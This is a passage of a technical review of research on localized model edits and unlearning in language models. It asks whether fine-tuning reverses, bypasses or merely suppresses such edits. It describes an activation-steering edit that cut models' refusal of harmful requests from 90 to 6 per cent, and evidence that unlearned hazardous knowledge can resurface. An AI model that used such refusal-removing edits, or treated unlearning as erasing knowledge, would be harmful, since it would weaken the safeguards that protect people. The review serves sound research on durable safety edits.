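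Li and Subramani's results suggest that a located circuit might not help even if it doesn't move during training. They switched off a task's own circuit and measured how far accuracy fell, then did the same with the circuits of five other tasks. The task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than the others with one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which many tasks seem to need, so a developer who trains those blocks isn't training anything specific to the target task.

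The lack of specificity can't be the whole explanation, because for most tasks, switching off the circuit did more damage than switching off a random set of components of the same size and type. It explains why another task's circuit might work just as well, but it doesn't fully explain why random components would. Chen and colleagues didn't train the circuit of an unrelated task, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

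### The "illusion of effectiveness"

Papers on knowledge editing and unlearning often report that updating located parameters clearly beats updating random ones. Chen and colleagues call this an "illusion of effectiveness" and attribute it to the choice of tasks. These papers mostly test factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLP blocks. If the circuit for such a task hardly changes during training, the circuit located beforehand stays roughly correct, and localization appears to work in general. The same procedure would have no advantage on a skill that depends on attention.

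They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn one task of each kind, WMDP-Bio (questions about hazardous biology) and Induction (the pattern-continuing task). Forgetting is 1 minus the accuracy on the task to be unlearned, and the retained task is again OpenBookQA.

| Task | Updating | Forgetting | Retained accuracy | CD, attention | CD, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Free | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
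| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | Free | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

Located updating beat random updating by 2.0 points of forgetting on WMDP-Bio and by 0.3 points on Induction. Chen and colleagues predicted this order, but the gaps are too small to support the claim. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores would be roughly 2 points. Chen and colleagues ran five random seeds and state that the 95 per cent intervals were narrow, but they report only one representative result for each condition and no intervals.

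Their own figures also suggest that a score can depend heavily on when training stops. When they trained on Induction without a retained task, accuracy under random updating was 0.33 after epoch 7, then 0.81, 0.67 and 0.92 after the next three epochs. Located updating finished at 0.89. If the unlearning runs varied even a tenth as much, we could learn very little from a gap of 0.3 or 2.0 points.

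The strategies also had little room to differ. On Induction, forgetting was above 0.95 with either strategy. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so random guessing would give a forgetting score of about 0.75, and both restricted strategies came close to that.

The circuit distances support the argument better than the scores do. The MLP part of the circuit moved less under located updating than under random updating on WMDP-Bio (0.74 against 0.96), but slightly more on Induction (1.11 against 1.05). This is some evidence that localization has different effects on the two tasks. But WMDP-Bio and Induction differ in many other ways, so one task of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

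Even if the rule holds, it doesn't count against localization for facts. Chen and colleagues accept that the starting circuit gives real guidance on knowledge tasks. The illusion is to assume that this also holds for skills. If they are right, the factual edits that ROME and MEMIT make are among those whose locations should stay valid longest.

The illusion that Chen and colleagues describe is different from a gain that fades with time. It comes from testing on tasks that favour the method, so it can arise without any later training.

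### Predicting the later circuit

If the starting circuit is out of date, a developer would do better to train the components that the task will use at the end. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic. They fine-tuned the model freely, extracted the resulting circuit, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This "future" localization did substantially better on both the target task and the retained task. The result supports the explanation, but the method isn't usable in practice because the developer has to complete the training before learning which components to train.

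CircuitLoRA, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, has the same limitation, because it needs the circuit from after fine-tuning as well as the one from before. It builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix as it is and trains a small update to add to it. The update's rank sets how complicated a change it can express. CircuitLoRA gives a higher rank to the five layers whose edges change most during fine-tuning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, it reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when Wang and colleagues chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2 and 81.7 per cent. These averages over five seeds show a clearer advantage over random layers than Chen and colleagues found for their starting circuits.

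Chen and colleagues noticed that circuits found with gradients moved less during later training. On arithmetic, edge attribution patching gave a CD of 1.27, against 1.42 for ACDC and 1.55 for a method that learns which edges to remove. Accuracy was similar for all three, between 0.71 and 0.74. They suggest that gradients give some indication of how the circuit will move, because training itself follows gradients.

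Three of the same researchers developed this idea in August 2026. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit from a very small trial run, which uses 1 per cent of the training data for one epoch at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. The trial run barely changes the model, but it shows in which direction training pushes the weights. They then estimate how important each component would be if training continued K times as far in that direction:

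E_later ≈ E_now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is a component's importance, Δθ is the change in the weights during the trial run, and S is the rate at which the importance changes as the weights change. Suppose a component has an importance of 0.1 today, which rises by 0.01 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.03 per step 20 steps later. The average rate is 0.02, so its predicted importance after 20 steps is 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5. It would then overtake a component whose importance stays at 0.3. The estimate assumes that the weights keep moving in a straight line during training, which they generally don't. Chen, Zhu and Wang try to allow for this by averaging over ten values of K.

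They used the predictions in two ways. In one, they trained the 20 per cent of individual weights with the highest predicted importance and froze the rest. In the other, they gave every matrix a LoRA update and set its rank between 1 and 32 according to the matrix's predicted importance. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B for different ways of choosing what to train.

| Basis for the choice | Arithmetic, single weights (%) | Arithmetic, whole matrices (%) | Logic, single weights (%) |
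|---|---|---|---|
| None (train everything) | 15.7 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Model before training | 55.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Model after the trial run | 87.2 | 99.6 | 92.8 |
| Predicted later model | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The table omits logic with whole matrices because every strategy scored above 99 per cent there. The paper also covers language understanding, but its two tables give scores for the same method that differ by exactly ten points, so at least one score must be wrong.

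The prediction method does best in every column. Its lead over localization in the trial-run model grew as the problems got harder, up to seven digits or six steps. It kept its lead on multi-step arithmetic in two larger models with 13 and 30 billion weights.

The table also conflicts with the May paper on arithmetic. The starting circuit now beats a random choice by 12 points with single weights and by 7 with whole matrices, whereas in May it had no substantial advantage. On logic, it still has none. Given the arithmetic result, an out-of-date circuit may still be of some use. Neither paper explains why the results differ, but the papers differ in several respects. For example, the August arithmetic questions are multiple choice, and the whole-matrix version does not freeze any matrix completely.

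The baseline is another reason for caution. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing would score about 14 per cent. Ordinary full fine-tuning reached 15.7 per cent, so the model had hardly learned the task with these settings. The large gaps may partly reflect which strategies can train the model at all in three epochs at one fixed learning rate. Chen, Zhu and Wang don't report whether full fine-tuning would catch up with a better learning rate or longer training.

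They also checked the predictions directly on four other tasks, by comparing the 50 most important components with those of a fully fine-tuned model. The components located before training included 18 to 24 per cent of the right ones, which is 9 to 12 out of 50. The predicted components included 28 to 36 per cent, so about two-thirds of them were still wrong.

Locating components after the trial run found 18 to 22 per cent of the right ones, no better than locating them before training. Yet on arithmetic with single weights, choosing the weights after the trial run scored 31 points higher than using the starting circuit. If the benefit came from matching the later circuit, the two methods should have scored about the same. The overlap and accuracy figures come from different tasks, so this isn't decisive, but it suggests that the trial run helps for some other reason. It may pick out the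 weights that respond fastest to training. Among the top-ranked components, the extrapolated part of the estimate was at least ten times as large as the importance in the current model, so the existing circuit contributed little to the ranking.

The method also doesn't entirely avoid the full training run, because the useful range of K depends on the task. The range was about 10 to 80 for tasks on which the model started near zero, and 0 to 10 for tasks it already did well. Chen, Zhu and Wang found these ranges by checking the predictions against a fully fine-tuned model. They also trained a small network to choose K in advance, but that training used the same kind of comparison. A developer with a new task could use the published ranges if the task behaves like the ones already tested.

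### A circuit that stayed in place

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a circuit that is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention moves most. They studied why a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they reset eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint. This restored the correct answer in 69 to 92 per cent of the held-out cases where the hint had changed it. Resetting random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8 per cent.

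Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. The model began to follow hints in chat format. They reset the eight heads they had found in Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama, and this undid 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers. The list of heads from one fine-tuned model thus still worked in another that had been trained differently from the same base model.

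However, the weights of these heads did not make the trained model follow hints in chat format. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads into the trained model, it still followed hints about as often. In two other models, they traced most of the effect of a final reinforcement learning stage on one type of hint to attention in six layers below the lowest head they had identified. A circuit can therefore remain an accurate description of how a model produces a behaviour while training alters that behaviour by changing weights outside it. A developer who trained only the eight heads might be training the wrong weights, even with an up-to-date circuit.

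The finding has limits. The effect was spread over more heads in a 14-billion-weight model, and the circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. Gupta and colleagues changed activations while the model ran, but didn't permanently edit the heads' weights and then train the model further. Such an edit might last if the model kept using the same heads during later training, unless it learned another way to produce the same behaviour.

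## Does later training erase the edit or work around it?

When an edited model returns to its old answer after fine-tuning, training may have moved the edited weights back towards their old values, which is called reversal. Alternatively, training may have left those weights almost unchanged and altered other parts of the model until the edit no longer changed the answer, which is called a bypass. Freezing the edited weights would prevent reversal but not a bypass.

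The two-dimensional ROME example shows how a bypass can happen. The original matrix W was the identity, and the edited matrix Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The subject's key is (1, 0), for which W returns (1, 0) and Ŵ returns (0, 2). Suppose fine-tuning changes only the earlier layers, so that the subject's name now reaches the matrix as (0, 1). Both matrices return (0, 1) for this key, so the edit no longer affects the subject, even though the edited weights haven't changed. The old answer comes back if the later layers respond to (0, 1) as they used to respond to (1, 0), or if the model can get the answer from somewhere else.

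A block after the edited matrix can also learn to bypass the edit. If it adds (1, −2) to the edited matrix's output of (0, 2) whenever the subject appears, the result is (1, 0), which is what the original matrix produced. To reverse the edit, training would instead have to add a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−2, 0) to Ŵ. You can't distinguish a bypass from a reversal by testing only the model's answers.

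The old answer probably also returns more easily if the edit only suppressed it, so that the model still holds the fact but a stronger signal outweighs it. Later training can then bring the answer back by weakening that signal, without teaching the fact again.

### A brevity edit in five models

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested reversal most directly in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned all the weights, and measured the behaviour and the edited matrices afterward. One edit made answers shorter, and the other made the models decline fewer harmful requests.

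For the brevity edit, they used prompts that invite a long answer, such as "Explain the stock market." They ran the prompts with and without an instruction to be very brief, and used the difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, as a direction d for brevity. They then strengthened that direction in the matrices through which attention and MLP blocks write to the hidden state:

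W′ = W + a · ddᵀW

Here a is the strength of the edit. If W is the identity, d is (1, 0) and a is 0.5, the new matrix has rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). The part of the output along d grows by half, and the rest stays the same. Glass and colleagues ran 200 trials to search for per-layer strengths that shortened answers but changed the responses to ordinary prompts as little as possible. The edit can cover many layers, so it is less localized than a ROME edit to one matrix.

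They fine-tuned two copies of each edited model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general question-and-answer dataset, and the other with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own responses, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

To measure what was left of the edit, Glass and colleagues defined behavioural preservation. For brevity, with L as the average length of an answer in tokens, it is

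P = (L before the edit − L after fine-tuning) / (L before the edit − L after the edit)

Retention is the share of the edit's effect that remains after further training, measured against the original model. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that none of it does. Qwen3-14B averaged 30.8 tokens before the edit, 17.1 after it and 26.8 after SFT, so its retention is (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7, or 0.29.

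| Model | Tokens before edit | After edit | After SFT | P, SFT | After RL | P, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

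The brevity edit kept an average of 73 per cent of its effect under SFT, but none of the five models was close to that average. Three kept the whole effect or more, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's score was low partly because its answers were short, since SFT lengthened them by only about 10 tokens. The average under RL was 103 per cent.

The refusal edit lost more under SFT. The models declined 90 per cent of harmful requests before the edit, 6 per cent after it, 61 per cent after SFT and 7 per cent after RL. Preservation averaged 31 per cent under SFT and 98 per cent under RL.

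Glass and colleagues attribute this to the content of the training data. About 0.1 per cent of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, which would be roughly 260 in their sample, while few examples directly discourage brevity. This explanation fits the averages, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost its brevity. It is also untested, because they never varied the share of refusals.

The results don't show that RL disturbs edits less than SFT does. The two kinds of training used different data, and SFT ran for more than twice as many steps at ten times the learning rate. SFT also trained the models to write refusals word for word, whereas RL only gave harmful responses a low score. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the method, yet in their abstract they say the pressure on an edit comes partly from the training algorithm. A fair comparison would need at least the same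 prompts and the same amount of training.

Preservation also does not account for how the same training changes an unedited model. RL alone shortened the unedited Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 169.8 to 131.3 tokens. The edited copy averaged 77.4 tokens after RL, so the difference due to the edit fell from 84.7 tokens to 53.9. By that measure the edit kept 64 per cent of its effect, while the published preservation is 109 per cent. For the refusal edit in SOLAR, preservation instead understates the remaining effect. It is −4 per cent under SFT, which suggests that nothing was left, but the edited copy still declined only 62 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 79 per cent for an unedited copy given the same SFT.

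The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models gave even shorter answers after SFT than straight after the edit. SFT on OpenOrca might have shortened their answers even without the edit, but Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after SFT.

### What happened to the edited weights

To find out whether training had undone the edit in the weights, Glass and colleagues calculated a vector recovery ratio:

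ρ = (‖dᵀW after fine-tuning‖ − ‖dᵀW after the edit‖) / (‖dᵀW before the edit‖ − ‖dᵀW after the edit‖)

The vertical bars denote a vector's length. In the brevity example, dᵀW is the first row of the matrix. It is (1, 0) before the edit, with length 1, and (1.5, 0) after it, with length 1.5. If fine-tuning changed it to (1.25, 0), ρ would be (1.25 − 1.5) / (1 − 1.5) = 0.5, so training would have undone half the edit.

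Across all 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. For the refusal edit under SFT, ρ averaged 0.010, although 69 per cent of the behavioural effect had disappeared.

But ρ compares only lengths, so it can be close to zero even when training has changed the row's direction. If fine-tuning moved the row from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0.2), its length would be about 1.51 and ρ would be about −0.03, even though training had moved the row 40 per cent as far as the edit did. ρ can also be high when the row hasn't recovered. A row of (0, 1) has length 1, like the original row, so ρ would be 1 even though the row points in a different direction.

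Glass and colleagues therefore also calculated a reversal fraction. If E is the change that the edit made and U is the change that fine-tuning made, it is

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. A move from (1.5, 0) to (1.25, 0) gives 0.5, and a move to (1.5, 0.2) gives 0. The highest value in any run was 0.79 per cent, and the average was 0.09 per cent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't reverse the edits.

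This result is weaker evidence that training tends to work around an edit rather than erase it, because fine-tuning hardly changed these weights in any direction. Along the edited direction, the average change was 1.2 per cent of the weights' original size, which is too small to undo a substantial edit, whichever way the change points. The change was still about three times as large as the change along a random direction, so training did affect the edited direction.

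Glass and colleagues ruled out that fine-tuning had reversed the edit, and inferred that it had bypassed the edit instead. They did not trace how the behaviour returned, and they measured only the matrices they had edited. Fine-tuning also changed the attention query, key and value matrices, and those changes could produce something like the shifted key. The change in the edited matrices was small, but that does not prove it was harmless, because later layers might be very sensitive to it.

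### Old facts that remain after ROME and MEMIT

Holmov and colleagues have the best evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits leave the old fact in the model. They trained their mask on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. They also tested two models besides GPT-2 XL. The mask restored the preference for the old fact in 79 per cent of the unseen edits in a 3-billion-weight Llama model and 68 per cent in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. For MEMIT, the figures ranged from 70 to 78 per cent across the three models. The ROME mask also worked on kinds of facts that were absent from its training, restoring 77 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama.

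Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each block adds to the score of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the contribution of the edited MLP block from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention blocks in later layers then carried this signal forward, while later MLP blocks contributed about as much as before. With the mask in place, the attention contributions fell back. They conclude that the edit works by drawing attention to the new answer.

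Suppose the other layers still add 0.5 to the score of the old answer, and the edit adds 2 to the score of the new one. The model gives the new answer. If fine-tuning reduces the edit's contribution to 0.4, the model goes back to the old answer, even though a fifth of that contribution remains and fine-tuning has taught the model nothing about the fact.

Holmov and colleagues trained the mask specifically to favour the old answers, and they didn't fine-tune their edited models on ordinary data. Their result shows that a small change can restore the old answers, but ordinary training may not make that change. The account of attention is also better supported in GPT-2 XL than in Llama, where the new answer had an average probability of only 0.0002 after a ROME edit.

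They go further and call the masked weights necessary for an edit. When they kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate dropped from 98 to 38 per cent. Since some edits still worked, ROME can sometimes succeed without those weights. They report no comparison with a random mask, which might also have lowered the success rate.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines suppression in a much smaller network, where a feature can remain hidden below an activation threshold. Suppose a unit outputs its total input, or zero if that total is negative. It receives 0.8 when a feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and its bias is −1. The output is zero in both cases, so the feature seems to be gone. Raising the bias to −0.5 makes the feature visible again, with outputs of 0.3 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. In the experiments, restoring one saved bias partly exposed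 a hidden feature, but this could fail if training had also been free to change the internal representation. The study does not claim that language models behave the same way.

### Neurons that hide knowledge

Unlearning by ordinary training can suppress knowledge too. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to find out which neurons were responsible. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer as

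A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and ∂P/∂h is how fast the probability of the answer rises as the activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.2 has an influence of 0.4. If unlearning erases the knowledge, this figure should fall, perhaps to 0.1. But the neuron might also stay at 0.4 while another neuron goes from 0 to −0.3. The total is 0.1 in both cases, so the model is equally unlikely to give the answer. In the second case, later training could bring the answer back by disturbing the inhibiting neuron.

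Yang, Kim and colleagues made 3-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models unlearn facts about celebrities. In the Llama model, most of the unlearning methods increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key matrices of attention, which determine how tokens connect. Holmov and colleagues also found that attention mattered for suppression, although they studied a very different kind of edit.

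The evidence that this knowledge returns is strong when later training includes some of the forgotten questions, but weak when the training is unrelated. When Yang, Kim and colleagues retrained the unlearned Llama models on a tenth of the forgotten questions, models from three of the six existing unlearning methods exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on the rest. After training on 1,000 unrelated instruction examples, accuracy was only 14 to 33 per cent. They interpret this as recovery because the models had scored zero before, but the models had scored zero because the test kept only questions they got wrong. Each question had three options, so a model that started guessing would score about 33 per cent without recovering anything. In Qwen, only one method clearly exceeded that level after the unrelated training, at 64 per cent.

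Their most convincing result comes from adding a penalty to the unlearning method that discouraged any growth in negative influence. They trained the Llama model with and without it. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions, the model trained with the penalty answered 15 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 48 per cent for the model trained without it. Preventing the growth of inhibiting neurons seems to have made the unlearning more durable. These methods can update the whole model, so the penalty still needs to be tested on a localized edit.

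Influence scores measure how neurons affect an answer, but not whether the hidden states still contain it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests this more directly by copying hidden states into the original model, which has not unlearned the facts, and recording how much the score of the right answer drops. It does this first with hidden states from a model that never learned the facts, then with those from the unlearned model. If the drops at one layer are 4 and 1, that layer scores 1/4 = 0.25, which means the original model can still recover most of the answer from the unlearned model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average over layers, from 0 if the knowledge is intact to 1 if it is as absent as in the model that never learned it.

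This measure would wrongly count a fact as erased if training stored it in a form that the original model can't use. The shifted key in the ROME example is such a change.

### Concepts that return in other neurons

Some studies delete neurons and then look for the lost ability elsewhere in the model. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used small models fine-tuned to label the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then rose to 0.92 after two epochs of retraining.

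The concept also seemed to have moved. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that responded most to place names. After retraining, it held 9 per cent, and an earlier layer had the largest share. The neurons that took over had often represented something related. One originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and later also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

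The recovery is clear, but the evidence that the concept moves to earlier layers is weaker. Lo and colleagues identify concept neurons by rank, so once the top half are deleted, other neurons rise in the ranking whether or not they have learned anything. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, so the ranking can't have found the neurons the task needed most. Two of the paper's tables also give different locations for the concept in DistilGPT2 before any deletion, with 26 per cent of the top neurons in the last layer in one table and 7 per cent in the other. We therefore can't tell whether the shift to earlier layers is specific to deleting concept neurons.

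Retraining can also return a function to the components that originally performed it. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that ended with the wrong name, until it completed "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Mark" instead of "Rebecca". They then retrained it on correct sentences. The attention heads that had originally copied the right name went back to copying it, and the circuit looked much like the original one.

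Chhabra and colleagues studied what the heads did, so their result shows that the function recovered but not that the weights returned to their old values. They also retrained the model on the same task they had impaired. A localized edit resembles their experiment more than Lo and colleagues' in one respect, because the edited components are still there and could resume their old role. But later training on other data may do little to restore that role.

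Further training does not always work around an edit. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tested this in two networks of the ResNet family. When the researchers removed the neurons in the top tenth of the weight range, accuracy on a ten-class dataset fell to about 10 per cent, or chance level, and stayed there through 20 epochs of retraining. Accuracy recovered when they removed neurons from any other part of the range. Both networks were image classifiers, so the result may not hold for other kinds of model.

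### Measurements that separate reversal, bypass and suppression

To distinguish reversal from a bypass, a researcher needs the weights from before the edit, after the edit and after fine-tuning. The researcher also has to record the key that reaches the edited matrix, because the same matrix can have a large effect on one key and none on another. In the ROME example, the effect of the edit is the current matrix's output minus the original matrix's output for the same key.

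| Case | Rows of the current matrix | Current key | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the edit | (0, 0), (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Reversal | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bypass before the matrix | (0, 0), (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bypass after the matrix | (0, 0), (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The reversal fraction identifies the second row of the table, but it would be zero for both kinds of bypass, which differ in whether the edit still changes the matrix's output. In a real model the cases can occur together, and fine-tuning makes small changes to every matrix, so these measurements would only suggest where to look.

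To test why an edit was lost, a researcher could restore the edited matrices in the fine-tuned model to their exact values before fine-tuning. If the edit works again, changes in those matrices caused the loss, however small they were. If the pre-edit behaviour remains, the researcher can restore the earlier layers and then the later ones to find which changes matter. Weights that were trained together may not work well apart, so the researcher also needs to make the same swap in an unedited model that had the same fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues' experiment already produces most of the models needed for this test.

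Tests for suppression should come before the later training starts, because fine-tuning might teach the model the old fact again. Copying the edited model's hidden states into the original model can show whether they still contain the old answer. Influence scores can show whether the edit weakened the neurons that support the old answer or added others that oppose it. After fine-tuning, the most informative facts are those the training data never mention. If the old answers to these questions return, the model probably had them all along. *Hidden not Deleted* also recommends testing inputs from which the target is absent, which would catch a model that now gives the old answer to everything.

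## Does a location found by interpretability make an edit last longer?

An edit's location may affect how easily later training can reverse its effect. One view is that an edit lasts longer if it changes the components that produce the behaviour, because training then has less to rebuild the behaviour from. Another is that training can make almost any small set of weights produce a desired output, so an edit's success is weak evidence that its location was right. The evidence for the first view comes mostly from models that researchers retrained or prompted differently after the edit, while the evidence for the second comes mostly from scores taken immediately after it.

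### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made an early and direct case for the first view in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They build on research suggesting that a model recalls a fact in two stages. Early MLP blocks look up the fact and add information such as "plays basketball" to the hidden state at an athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract that information and use it to predict the next word. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only how a component affects the output, so Guo and colleagues call them output tracing. They suspected that these methods favour the extraction stage, and that an edit there leaves the fact in the hidden state, where the model can still reach it by another route.

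A toy model shows why an edit's location could affect whether it survives further training. Suppose the lookup stage stores a 1 for each of 64 athletes, the extraction stage multiplies it by a shared weight w = 1, and the model answers "basketball" if the result is above 0.5. An edit can remove that answer by setting either w or all 64 stored numbers to 0. Suppose the model is then retrained on the correct sport of 32 of the athletes. If the edit set w to 0, training raises w again, and the answer returns for the other 32 athletes as well. If the edit set the stored numbers to 0, changing w has no effect, so training has to restore each number separately, and the numbers for the 32 athletes not in the retraining data stay at 0. A real edit can't be this crude, because it must not change the answers for other athletes.

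Guo and colleagues found the lookup stage for sports by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state, to predict an athlete's sport after each layer. They chose the MLP blocks where the probe's accuracy rose fastest, which were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The facts in CounterFact have too many different answers for such a probe, so the team used path patching, which corrupts only the signal that one component sends to another. They first identified the components that directly affect the answer and took them as the extraction stage, then chose the MLP blocks that affect the answer most through those components.

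Output tracing selected different locations. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching, a fast approximation to causal tracing, selected 60 per cent of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks but 9 per cent of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing selected 30 per cent of the weights in the extraction blocks and 36 per cent of those in the lookup blocks.

The team then fine-tuned only the selected components. They reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, changed 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, or made the model unlearn the sport of every basketball player. For comparison, they made the same edits in random components, in random MLP blocks, in all MLP blocks and in the whole model. When they edited facts, all these choices did about equally well on the prompt used for the edit. But on multiple-choice questions about the reassigned athletes, edits to the lookup layers beat the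 other methods by more than 40 percentage points. The next table shows how often the model still gave the original answer after unlearning basketball.

| Components trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |

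The attribution patching edit is the clearest warning here, because it succeeded completely on the original prompt but failed 77 per cent of the time on the other. The questions had four options, so a guessing model would pick basketball 25 per cent of the time. The first three rows are all near or below that level, so the differences between them may mean little. The last row isn't a fair test of random locations, because that edit barely worked to begin with. Guo and colleagues report that the best learning rate depended strongly on the location, yet they gave the random components the rate they had tuned for causal tracing.

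In a relearning test of durability, they retrained the model on the correct sports of half the reassigned athletes and tested it on the other half. The model recovered as much as 63 per cent of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. A probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after output-tracing edits, and did so least often after lookup edits. The test halves contained only 8 or 32 athletes, but a gap this large across three models is unlikely to be due to chance.

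The advantage over random locations is much less certain. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the random and whole-model edits as "competitive" with the lookup edits under relearning. So their results are good evidence that a badly chosen location makes an edit easier to undo, but weaker evidence that a well-chosen one makes it harder. The relearning result also comes from a single task. On CounterFact, the model never relearned more than 7 per cent, whatever the location, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. When the team had edited the model to say that every player of a sport played golf, relearning half of the players brought back all the others at every location, because the model could infer the rest.

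### A model whose storage location is known

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison exactly. In the closest later test, *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues chose in advance where the model would store knowledge, so they didn't have to find it. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details such as email addresses. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, excluding a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three contained the people to retain.

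The team compared four unlearning methods. An "oracle" trained only the 15 per cent of weights that held the unwanted details. The other three, AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, had no access to the location of those weights. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules, while SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely without first choosing a location.

Boglioni and colleagues measured how well a method targeted the right weights by calculating the probability that a random weight inside the right set showed more sign of the edit than a random weight outside it. A method that ignored location would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the oracle 0.915. But SimNPO made the model forget the addresses nearly as well as the oracle did, so a test of forgetting right after the edit would hardly have distinguished a precise edit from one spread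 across the model.

Further training did reveal differences between the methods, at least for email addresses. The team fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other invented people, then counted how many of the 100 people to be forgotten had their email address leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the addresses. SimNPO's leaked fewer, and the oracle's leaked the fewest. SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences as well as the oracle did.

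This supports the first view, but the oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues don't report results for the oracle's objective on a random 15 per cent of the weights, so part of the benefit might come from training any small share of the model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex also made the model forget less initially, so it may never have forgotten some of the addresses that leaked later. The oracle shows what perfect knowledge of the location might achieve, but interpretability methods have to find the location first. Boglioni and colleagues add that ordinary models may not store memories in such a confined way.

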